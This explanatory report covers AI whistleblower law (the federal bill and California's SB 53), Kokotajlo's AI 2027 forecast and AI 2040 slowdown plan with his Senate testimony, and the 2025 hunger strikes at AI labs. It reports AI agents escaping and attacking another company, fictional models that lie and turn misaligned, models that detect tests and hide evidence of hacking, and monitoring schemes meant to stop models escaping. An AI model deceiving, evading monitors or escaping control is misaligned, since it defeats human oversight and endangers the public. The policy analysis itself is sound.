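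Mitchell asked for federal research money and for companies to document and disclose how they build their systems. Harris went furthest. He wanted AI companies to need a licence, as doctors and lawyers do, and to lose it if they broke a code of conduct. A licensing authority could stop a particular company from working, which none of Toner's six measures would do. Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had already put licensing in their draft framework, so this was hardly a radical demand at the hearing. None of the witnesses asked for a pause or a halt. Blumenthal brought up a ban near the end, but only to reject it, saying AI had "enormous potential for good".

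The witnesses agreed most closely on whistleblowing. Mitchell said that an employee now faces a rich company and its lawyers alone, and suggested an agency that people could call with hypothetical questions. Saunders wanted protection to cover suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Toner said that because there were so few rules on AI, alarming conduct was often legal, and an employee had to guess whether, say, a safety problem was "enough of a financial issue" to interest the SEC. Every new duty that Congress or a state placed on the labs would make some of that conduct a violation, which existing whistleblower law would then cover.

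### From a securities complaint to a federal bill

The SEC was a natural place to start because whistleblowers had complained to it that July about OpenAI's agreements, and it already had rules that fitted. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the SEC later used it to attack the tactics companies used to buy silence (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The SEC can act against a contract that obstructs reports to it, but that does little for an employee who is worried about a dangerous model rather than a breach of securities law.

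Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, tried to fill that gap in May 2025 with a bill co-sponsored by three Democrats and two other Republicans. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office repeated the complaint about restrictive exit agreements and their "chilling effect" on people who want to approach the federal government.

Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer could not punish a worker for reporting any of the following:

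- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, who could report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department made no final decision within 180 days, sue the employer. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the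 dispute into private arbitration.

The bill would probably have protected Aschenbrenner's security memo to OpenAI's board, but not his sharing of a planning document with outside researchers.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as compulsory to pass. In August Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

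Two other proposals overlap with it. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft of June 2026, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In October, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. The Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) linked the bill to a new film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

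### California's SB 53

California moved faster, and SB 53 became law in September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), analyses the two ways the law's whistleblower rules work.

First, SB 53 gave the labs new legal duties. A frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false statements about such risks. California already protected any employee who reports a breach of law to the authorities. So if a large lab publishes a misleading safety claim, any of its Californian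 employees can now report it to the state with legal protection. Toner had described this effect to the Senate.

Second, SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The conditions are strict:

- The employee must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean a few people on the safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide.
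- The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The danger must come from a model that gives expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large.

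Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk of OpenAI's agents escaping, as they did in July 2026, and told a government body. An autonomous break-in is the type of event SB 53 covers, but the employee would also have needed good reason to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The federal bill's standard of "substantial and specific danger" is much easier to meet.

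Coverage also depends on the employer. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also passed the revenue test. An employee of Anthropic or Google DeepMind could not then be sure that SB 53 applied. More companies may have crossed the computing threshold by now, since a company does so as soon as it starts one sufficiently large training run. The law does not cover contractors, even though labs often hire them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

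SB 53 requires something close to the anonymous channel the 2024 signers wanted. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on what it is doing about their reports. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any director a report accuses, as Tech Policy Press explained in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. But the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who sent a report, so the anonymity is not verifiable in the letter's sense. Outsiders often cannot judge such channels. In *Call on AI Companies*, a coalition of whistleblowing organisations, scholars and AI groups asked the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies.

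The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a firm with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can win damages and attorney's fees. The burden of proof can also shift to the employer, which helps because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Unless the launch would have broken a law, SB 53 might not have helped her, because her concerns fell well outside its definition of catastrophe.

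### What a worried employee can disclose in late 2026

For someone employed under California law, the position is roughly this:

| What the employee reports | Who has protection | To whom they can report it |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of law, including the duties in SB 53 | Any employee | A government or law enforcement agency, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for such risks | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
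| A serious but smaller danger that breaks no law | Nobody under California's rules | n/a |
| Any of these, told to the press or the public | Nobody explicitly | n/a |

New York's whistleblower law is broader, covering reports of significant danger to even one person. In the rest of the country, according to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws vary and mostly protect only reports of illegal acts.

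Protection here means that an employer may not punish an employee for making a report. Even without this protection, an employee who hasn't signed an agreement against it may lawfully say in public that superintelligence could kill everyone, though the company might then fire them. Publishing confidential test results could also breach a contract. The 2024 signers wanted companies to tolerate such disclosures when every other channel had failed, but neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would require this.

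SB 53 may not protect even testimony to Congress like Saunders's. It protects reports of catastrophic risk to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. Grassley's bill would explicitly protect reports to them.

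## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts and his plan for a slowdown

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and two months later asked AI companies to let their employees speak out. He and a small team then published two long scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, forecast where the race between the labs might lead, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, recommends a way to avoid that outcome. In September 2026 he asked the US government to make the leading labs use far less of their computing power for AI research.

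### A forecast written as a story

In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that forecast AI developments year by year. He meant to continue it up to AGI, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his job at OpenAI limited how much he could speculate in public. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to produce the sequel.

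*AI 2027* had five authors. Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting contest run by the think tank RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it readable. Kokotajlo was the only one of the five whose biography mentioned a job at a frontier lab. The scenario had many readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

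AI 2027 extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It also draws on wargames, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. It describes one concrete future in instalments, so that anyone can check it against events. It warns that everything after 2026 is far less certain, because from then on the AI in the story speeds up its own development.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to do AI research. The story tracks how fast OpenBrain advances with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes three weeks' worth of such progress in one week.

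| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human at coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 after more training, now doing most of the research | 10 |

In this account, automated coding does not lead straight to superintelligence. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because experiments still take time and Agent-3 is weak at "research taste", the judgement of what to study next. But once a company has automated coding, it can quickly build practice tasks that train this judgement. By June most human researchers can't usefully contribute.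 Even then, overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which still grows at its usual rate. By the end of the year AI has overtaken people at every task.

OpenBrain's staff meanwhile lose track of what their AI is doing. Agent-3 reasons partly in long lists of numbers instead of English, and people need several days to check what it does in one day. It lies less often as training goes on, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. The company presses ahead anyway, because China has stolen Agent-2 and nobody there wants to lose the lead.

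*AI 2027* based its date for automated coding on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR rates a model by the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI 2027* started from 30 minutes and estimated that a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of a little over a year. It assumed that the first doubling in length would take four months and that each later one would take 15% less time than the one before. Getting from half an hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings. At a steady four months each, they would take four years, which would put the superhuman coder in spring 2029. With the 15% reductions, they take about 23 months, which leads to March 2027, when Agent-3 appears. The assumption that the trend would speed up therefore makes the date about two years earlier.

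AI 2027's model gave a median of 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, though 2027 was the single most likely year. The authors' personal medians ranged from 2028 to 2030.

The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that its next model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the news leaks. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is close behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts it and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summed up the two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". AI 2027 recommends neither. Its slowdown ending is a guess at how things might turn out less badly, and it leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

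### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, but they averaged by category because almost half of the 15 were about computing power.

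OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They had expected the best model to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 74.5%. They had also imagined a leading lab three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap among the top American companies was two months at most. Their worst problem was their starting point, which overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

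At 65% of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. One reason for the change was that the task lengths METR measures had been doubling faster than he had assumed. The other, more subjective reason was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount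 but was still two years later than Kokotajlo's, at mid-2030.

By August the team put the real pace at 70–90% of the story's. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also introduced a simpler way of estimating the date, based on how much faster AI makes a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up was 2x and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20x. He assumed that the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

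The starting figure of 2x is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated 4x in a survey, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from there gives spring 2030. Even a very pessimistic reading of today's tools therefore delays the result by only two years, which is reassuring for the method. These dates all depend on the trend continuing. The team says they also assume that labs go as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date would not count against the forecast if a government had slowed the labs down.

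The clearest miss so far is the story's timeline for China, which has the government starting to merge the country's AI companies and giving the merged group large amounts of computing power by mid-2026. The team wrote in August that this had not happened.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that the whole research process, not just the coding, would be automated by the end of 2028. He said this larger step "could happen any year now".

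### Those who expect it to take longer

Some of the doubters helped with the original work. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*'s timelines, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Six months after publication it still held this view, which it called the "Not-So-Fast Thesis". It quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told an interviewer that what was holding coding agents back was "actually making it work", and who also expected much longer timelines.

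That remark quickly became outdated as a description of coding tools. By February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. But the longer forecast is still open, because a lab where AI writes nearly every line of code would still keep its engineers if people were deciding what the AI should write and whether the result was any good.

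Lifland remains the most informative sceptic because he uses the same model and data as Kokotajlo. In a post by the AI Futures Project, he guessed that the biggest part of the gap between them was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo sees progress in coding agents as apparently leading to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland it looks slower. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts weren't converging as the dates approached, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

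### What Plan A recommends

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Larsen started work on the plan and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo supplied many of the main ideas and much of the text, and Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt were the other authors. They announced it in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan they knew of.

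The plan is again written as a year-by-year story. Without intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. In 2029 an American president decides that the race must end and proposes a deal to China, which accepts because it fears the same dangers and is also losing. The deal delays superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote a story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail a believable world where the proposal succeeds.

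The agreement rests on four principles:

1. Buy time. Governments forbid the sudden acceleration that would come from automated AI research. The US and China set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together, at a pace that lets safety work keep up.
2. Total research transparency. Labs publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and a company would find it very hard to train secret loyalties into its AI.
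3. Diffuse AI broadly. Many companies in many countries reach about the same level. This mostly follows from the first two principles, because competitors catch up when the leaders slow down and publish their methods.
4. Make progress reversible. If the deal collapses after years of chip production, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster than before. So the US and China agree to build new data centres where the other side can destroy them without starting a war. China's go in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The agreement also favours progress through bigger data centres over progress through cleverer algorithms, because nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread.

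The second principle is unusual for worried former employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets better, while his former colleague Kokotajlo proposes sharing most of them. Each position makes sense on its own assumptions. Secrecy protects a lead, but Plan A describes the lead itself as dangerous because it lets one company or country go first with nobody able to check its work.

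### How each side would check the other

The plan assumes that the US and China will try to cheat. It therefore regulates chips, which are hard to hide, and not software, which anyone can copy. Most of them sit in giant data centres that each use a whole power plant's worth of electricity, and only a few factories make them. The checks come in stages:

1. Big buyers and sellers of chips declare their transactions, starting with companies that have bought about $100 million worth. Each government sends inspectors to the other's sites.
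2. All new training stops for about a year. Existing models keep running, and inspectors fit devices in the data centres to confirm that no one is training there.
3. Chips move to licensed data centres that both sides can audit, and auditors at the factories make sure new chips go there too. Training then resumes in the open.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's account of the scheme, reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the plan itself, each side is satisfied that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Some chips stay hidden on either figure, but the team calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first round of monitoring hardware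 at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Friedman makes the most thorough case against the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He accepts that large data centres are easier to monitor than ordinary software, but argues that the checks would still require trust. Both governments would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and believe that the inspectors weren't spying. He points out that the team admits in its own assessment that many of the necessary devices do not exist and that some of the core work has not begun, yet in its scenario the whole system is running within about three years.

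Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show a government that its rival has broken a rule, but can't give either government a reason to keep to the deal as the balance of power shifts. China would gain access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. He also thinks that placing data centres where a rival can destroy them might tempt someone to strike first in a crisis, because data centres, unlike hidden nuclear missiles, could not survive an attack.

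In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that the deal would work less like a treaty and more like the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would talk constantly and plan together, even though neither side trusted the other. The example doesn't support his case well enough, because that alliance was fighting a common enemy, it fell apart soon after the enemy lost, and the Americans never let the Soviets inspect the Manhattan Project. Plan A requires openness about the most sensitive technology for ten years or more. Friedman proposes starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections and building up, which is slower but easier to begin.

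Other critics think the plan is wrong to focus on data centres. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. In that case, he said, controlling data centres would not help, and publishing research would make matters worse. He wanted restrictions on who may learn about new methods, and ideally a ban on creating new models. An author replied that restricting speech would damage the public's ability to judge the risks. The author also conceded that an indefinite halt, which appears in the document as "Plan S", was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

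### The pause at expert level, and the odds

From 2030 to 2035, the story's labs keep building better models under the rising ceiling, then stop at the level of top human experts in every field. Because these AIs may not be trustworthy, safety depends mainly on keeping them in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people.

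The plan pauses there so that enormous numbers of expert-level AIs can work on alignment within those limits. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably not solve the problem in a decade, whereas a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. He is not sure of this. If the AIs fail, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours. The date in the title is only what happens in the story, and Astral Codex Ten adds that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be certain, people should give them that time.

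Even during the pause, the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% in a single year, only 8% of Americans still having jobs by 2036–37, and the government paying everyone a dividend. The team uses this picture to answer people who say that a slowdown would throw away the benefits of AI. The answer works only if the technology is as powerful as the team thinks. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI turns out to be more ordinary, slowing it would delay useful inventions "for no reason". Alexander had more or less conceded this in his introduction, where he wrote that if the world is on course for only a few clever gadgets in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

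The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. 80,000 Hours gives their odds that something like it happens as 5–20%, while a supplement to the plan gives 3–15%. In that supplement Lifland also estimated how each strategy would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029, as Hamamoto reports:

| Strategy | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
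|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's programme and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation, without sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading lab gives up part of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

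Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in Plan A being much better than Plans B to D. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about Plan A and puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%. Friedman quotes another of the team's estimates, a chance of about 48% that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because both can hold only if most failures of the deal end without disaster. That would depend heavily on the fourth principle, and therefore on those data centres in Canada and Mongolia.

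The plan also starts slightly too late if Kokotajlo's own forecast is right. Its default date of 2030 reflects Larsen's expectations, and Kokotajlo thinks events will probably move faster. His median for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, but in the story the US and China don't reach a deal until 2029. By July he was telling interviewers that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that this would slow China as well, since Chinese labs build largely on American progress.

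### What he asked the Senate for

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had also heard Saunders and Toner two years before. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate their own research. After that, he said, people would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on explanations written by the AIs to know what was going on.

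Kokotajlo expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect just as it became more dangerous. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test proves less. Researchers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning, but he thought they were losing that ability. AIs that are extremely good at hacking could also hide the evidence of what they had done.

Kokotajlo then made two requests, the first for far more transparency. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

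The second was to move computing power away from AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for this research. Cutting that share to 10%, for example, would slow the race and leave more for customers and safety research. In July he had suggested a limit of 20%.

Such a limit would slow research without stopping it. Going from half to a tenth would leave a lab with a fifth of its previous research computing. If the lab's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to its old level in a little over two years, though it would still be well below what it would have been without the limit. Regulators would also have to define research, and labs would have an incentive to label their experiments as something else. The first request would therefore also help with enforcement, because a government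 needs to see what a lab's chips are doing to enforce a limit on them.

Placed on the scale from free speech to a full halt, his requests have moved a long way:

| Date | What Kokotajlo asked for | Who would have to act | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Freedom for employees to warn | The labs | 1 |
| August 2024 | California's bill SB 1047 | A state legislature | 2 |
| April 2025 | Nothing (*AI 2027* was a forecast) | n/a | n/a |
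| July 2026 | A verified slowdown, then a pause at expert level | The US, China and eventually most other countries | 4, later 5 |
| September 2026 | Research transparency and much less computing power for AI research | The US government | 2 and 4 |

Plan A is mainly a slowdown, but it also includes a pause from the mid-2030s, when nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence until researchers had solved alignment. Weaker AI would stay in use everywhere. This is close to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 demand, except that the ban would start later and lifting it would not require public support. The plan's temporary, year-long stop to new training is the closest Kokotajlo has come to proposing a full halt.

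Kokotajlo's position has changed because he has lost confidence that companies will restrain themselves. He already thought in 2024 that the labs' work could end in catastrophe, and he complained then that OpenAI had abandoned its plan for voluntary commitments that would lead to regulation. In 2026 he told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to slow down but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet", and that the government should step in. He said that if they meant it, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow.

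He has also given two different answers on whether to ask only for what seems winnable. He told Axios, when discussing Plan A, that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen. When he had five minutes to speak to the Senate, he left out the deal with China and the pause at expert level and asked for two things that Congress could begin on its own.

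## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, five months after Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027*, four men went on hunger strike to protest the race to build superintelligence. One sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, two sat outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and the fourth fasted in India on a livestream. None of them had worked at a frontier lab. Their demands went further than almost anything insiders had asked for by then, but only one of them wanted a company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

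### Four fasts

Guido Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September and went 30 days without food, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida. Zhou (2025) reported in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* that Reichstadter had put his career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he had already spent 14 days on hunger strike in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

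Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. He had worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, and had then moved into podcasts and films about AI. News reports called him a "former AI researcher", which could give the impression that he had left a lab. He ended his strike on 11 September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Denys Sheremet, a student who had travelled from Amsterdam to join him, continued until 23 September and fasted for 16 days.

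The fourth was Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* reported that he had graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 2023 and completed a training programme in machine learning safety. He committed to fasting for at least 18 days but not to death, though he said he might consider that if superintelligence were probably less than a year away. A reader of his post, *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, asked why anyone would change course for someone who had ruled out fasting to death. Shadrach answered that he wanted the attention of the general public as well as the labs.

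### What each of them demanded

Reichstadter asked the most of a single company. In his statement, posted online as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", repair the harm done, and do everything in their power to end the race. He also left a letter for Dario Amodei with a security guard in the lobby. If Amodei would not stop, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person why he felt entitled to put other people's lives at risk. He told Zhou that he hoped the major powers would agree to prohibit advanced AI, but his demand that Anthropic halt did not depend on such an agreement.

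His condition for ending the fast was much more modest. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he said in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*. Amodei could have met that condition with one conversation and then continued training models.

In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. This is a conditional pause, step 4 on the scale from free speech to a full halt. Sheremet asked for the same thing.

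A few days into the fast, Trazzi also made a weaker demand in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), an essay that Business Insider wrote up from a conversation with him. He asked Hassabis to commit "not to release another frontier model" if the other leading companies did the same. In the same essay, he said the real danger would come when AI could automate its own research. A lab could reach that point without releasing anything, because it could still train models and use them in-house. The version about development fits his fears much better, and he went back to it in later protests, so it is probably the one he meant.

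| Striker | Length of fast | Who had to act | Demand | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter | 30 days | Anthropic | Stop, and help end the global race | None |
| Trazzi | About a week | Google DeepMind | Promise to halt frontier development | All other major companies agree to halt |
| Sheremet | 16 days | Google DeepMind | The same promise | The same |
| Shadrach | At least 18 days planned | The US and China | A treaty to pause further AI research | Both governments agree |

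The San Francisco Standard reported that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies also paused, but Reichstadter had set no such condition.

The condition weakened Trazzi's demand but made it easy to grant. Mikhail Samin, who criticised the strikes online, thought it extremely unlikely that every other major company would agree to stop unless the US government told them to. He would have preferred Trazzi to ask Hassabis to call on the government to stop all the companies. Samin was right that the promise alone would not have stopped anything, but it could still have been useful, because campaigners could then have asked other chief executives why they wouldn't make the same promise.

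### Why Anthropic, and how the companies reacted

Before beginning his own fast, Trazzi commented under Reichstadter's statement to explain the choice of Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab that takes safety most seriously. He said that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate inside the company than at other labs. Amodei had spoken publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if the company treated the protester badly. Reichstadter's group, Stop AI, had already got into trouble at OpenAI, where its members had chained themselves up. Trazzi also thought Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.

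The meeting apparently never took place. The San Francisco Standard found that, two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not responded publicly. Reichstadter told Sheremet in a video call that he hoped to find "10 people of integrity" at the company, a reference to the biblical story in which ten righteous people would have been enough to save Sodom.

There is a little more evidence of sympathy from individual employees in London. Trazzi said during the fast that people from Google, Google DeepMind and Meta had stopped to offer support. Months later he released a 22-minute documentary as his answer to Samin. In the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind", but he didn't name them or say what they had done. Encouraging a protester on the pavement carries little risk, so even if his account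 is accurate, it doesn't show that any of them would have made his demand in their own names.

### What the strikes changed

No company stopped or slowed anything because of the fasts. The strongest evidence that they had any effect is a remark Hassabis made four months later. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered "I think so", according to a newsletter by Robert Wright quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

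Trazzi's new group, Stop The AI Race (2026), pointed out that this had been the main request of the London protest. The two are similar, but Hassabis said he would probably argue for a pause, whereas Trazzi had asked DeepMind to commit to halting. Hassabis also said he had always dreamed of labs cooperating in the run-up to AGI. If so, he held the view before the protest. The protest may have made a journalist more likely to ask him the question, but nothing he said shows that it did.

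On 21 March 2026 Stop The AI Race took the demand for a conditional pause to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking all three chief executives to commit to it. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted dozens of marchers. For a second march in July, Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, expected about 200 people from 13 groups and added China to the condition. Scott Alexander described about half of those marching as part of the AI safety movement and the rest as coming from groups that mostly opposed data centres. The novelist Robin Sloan, who also went, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI, but admired the elegance of asking each lab to pause only if every other major lab "credibly does the same".

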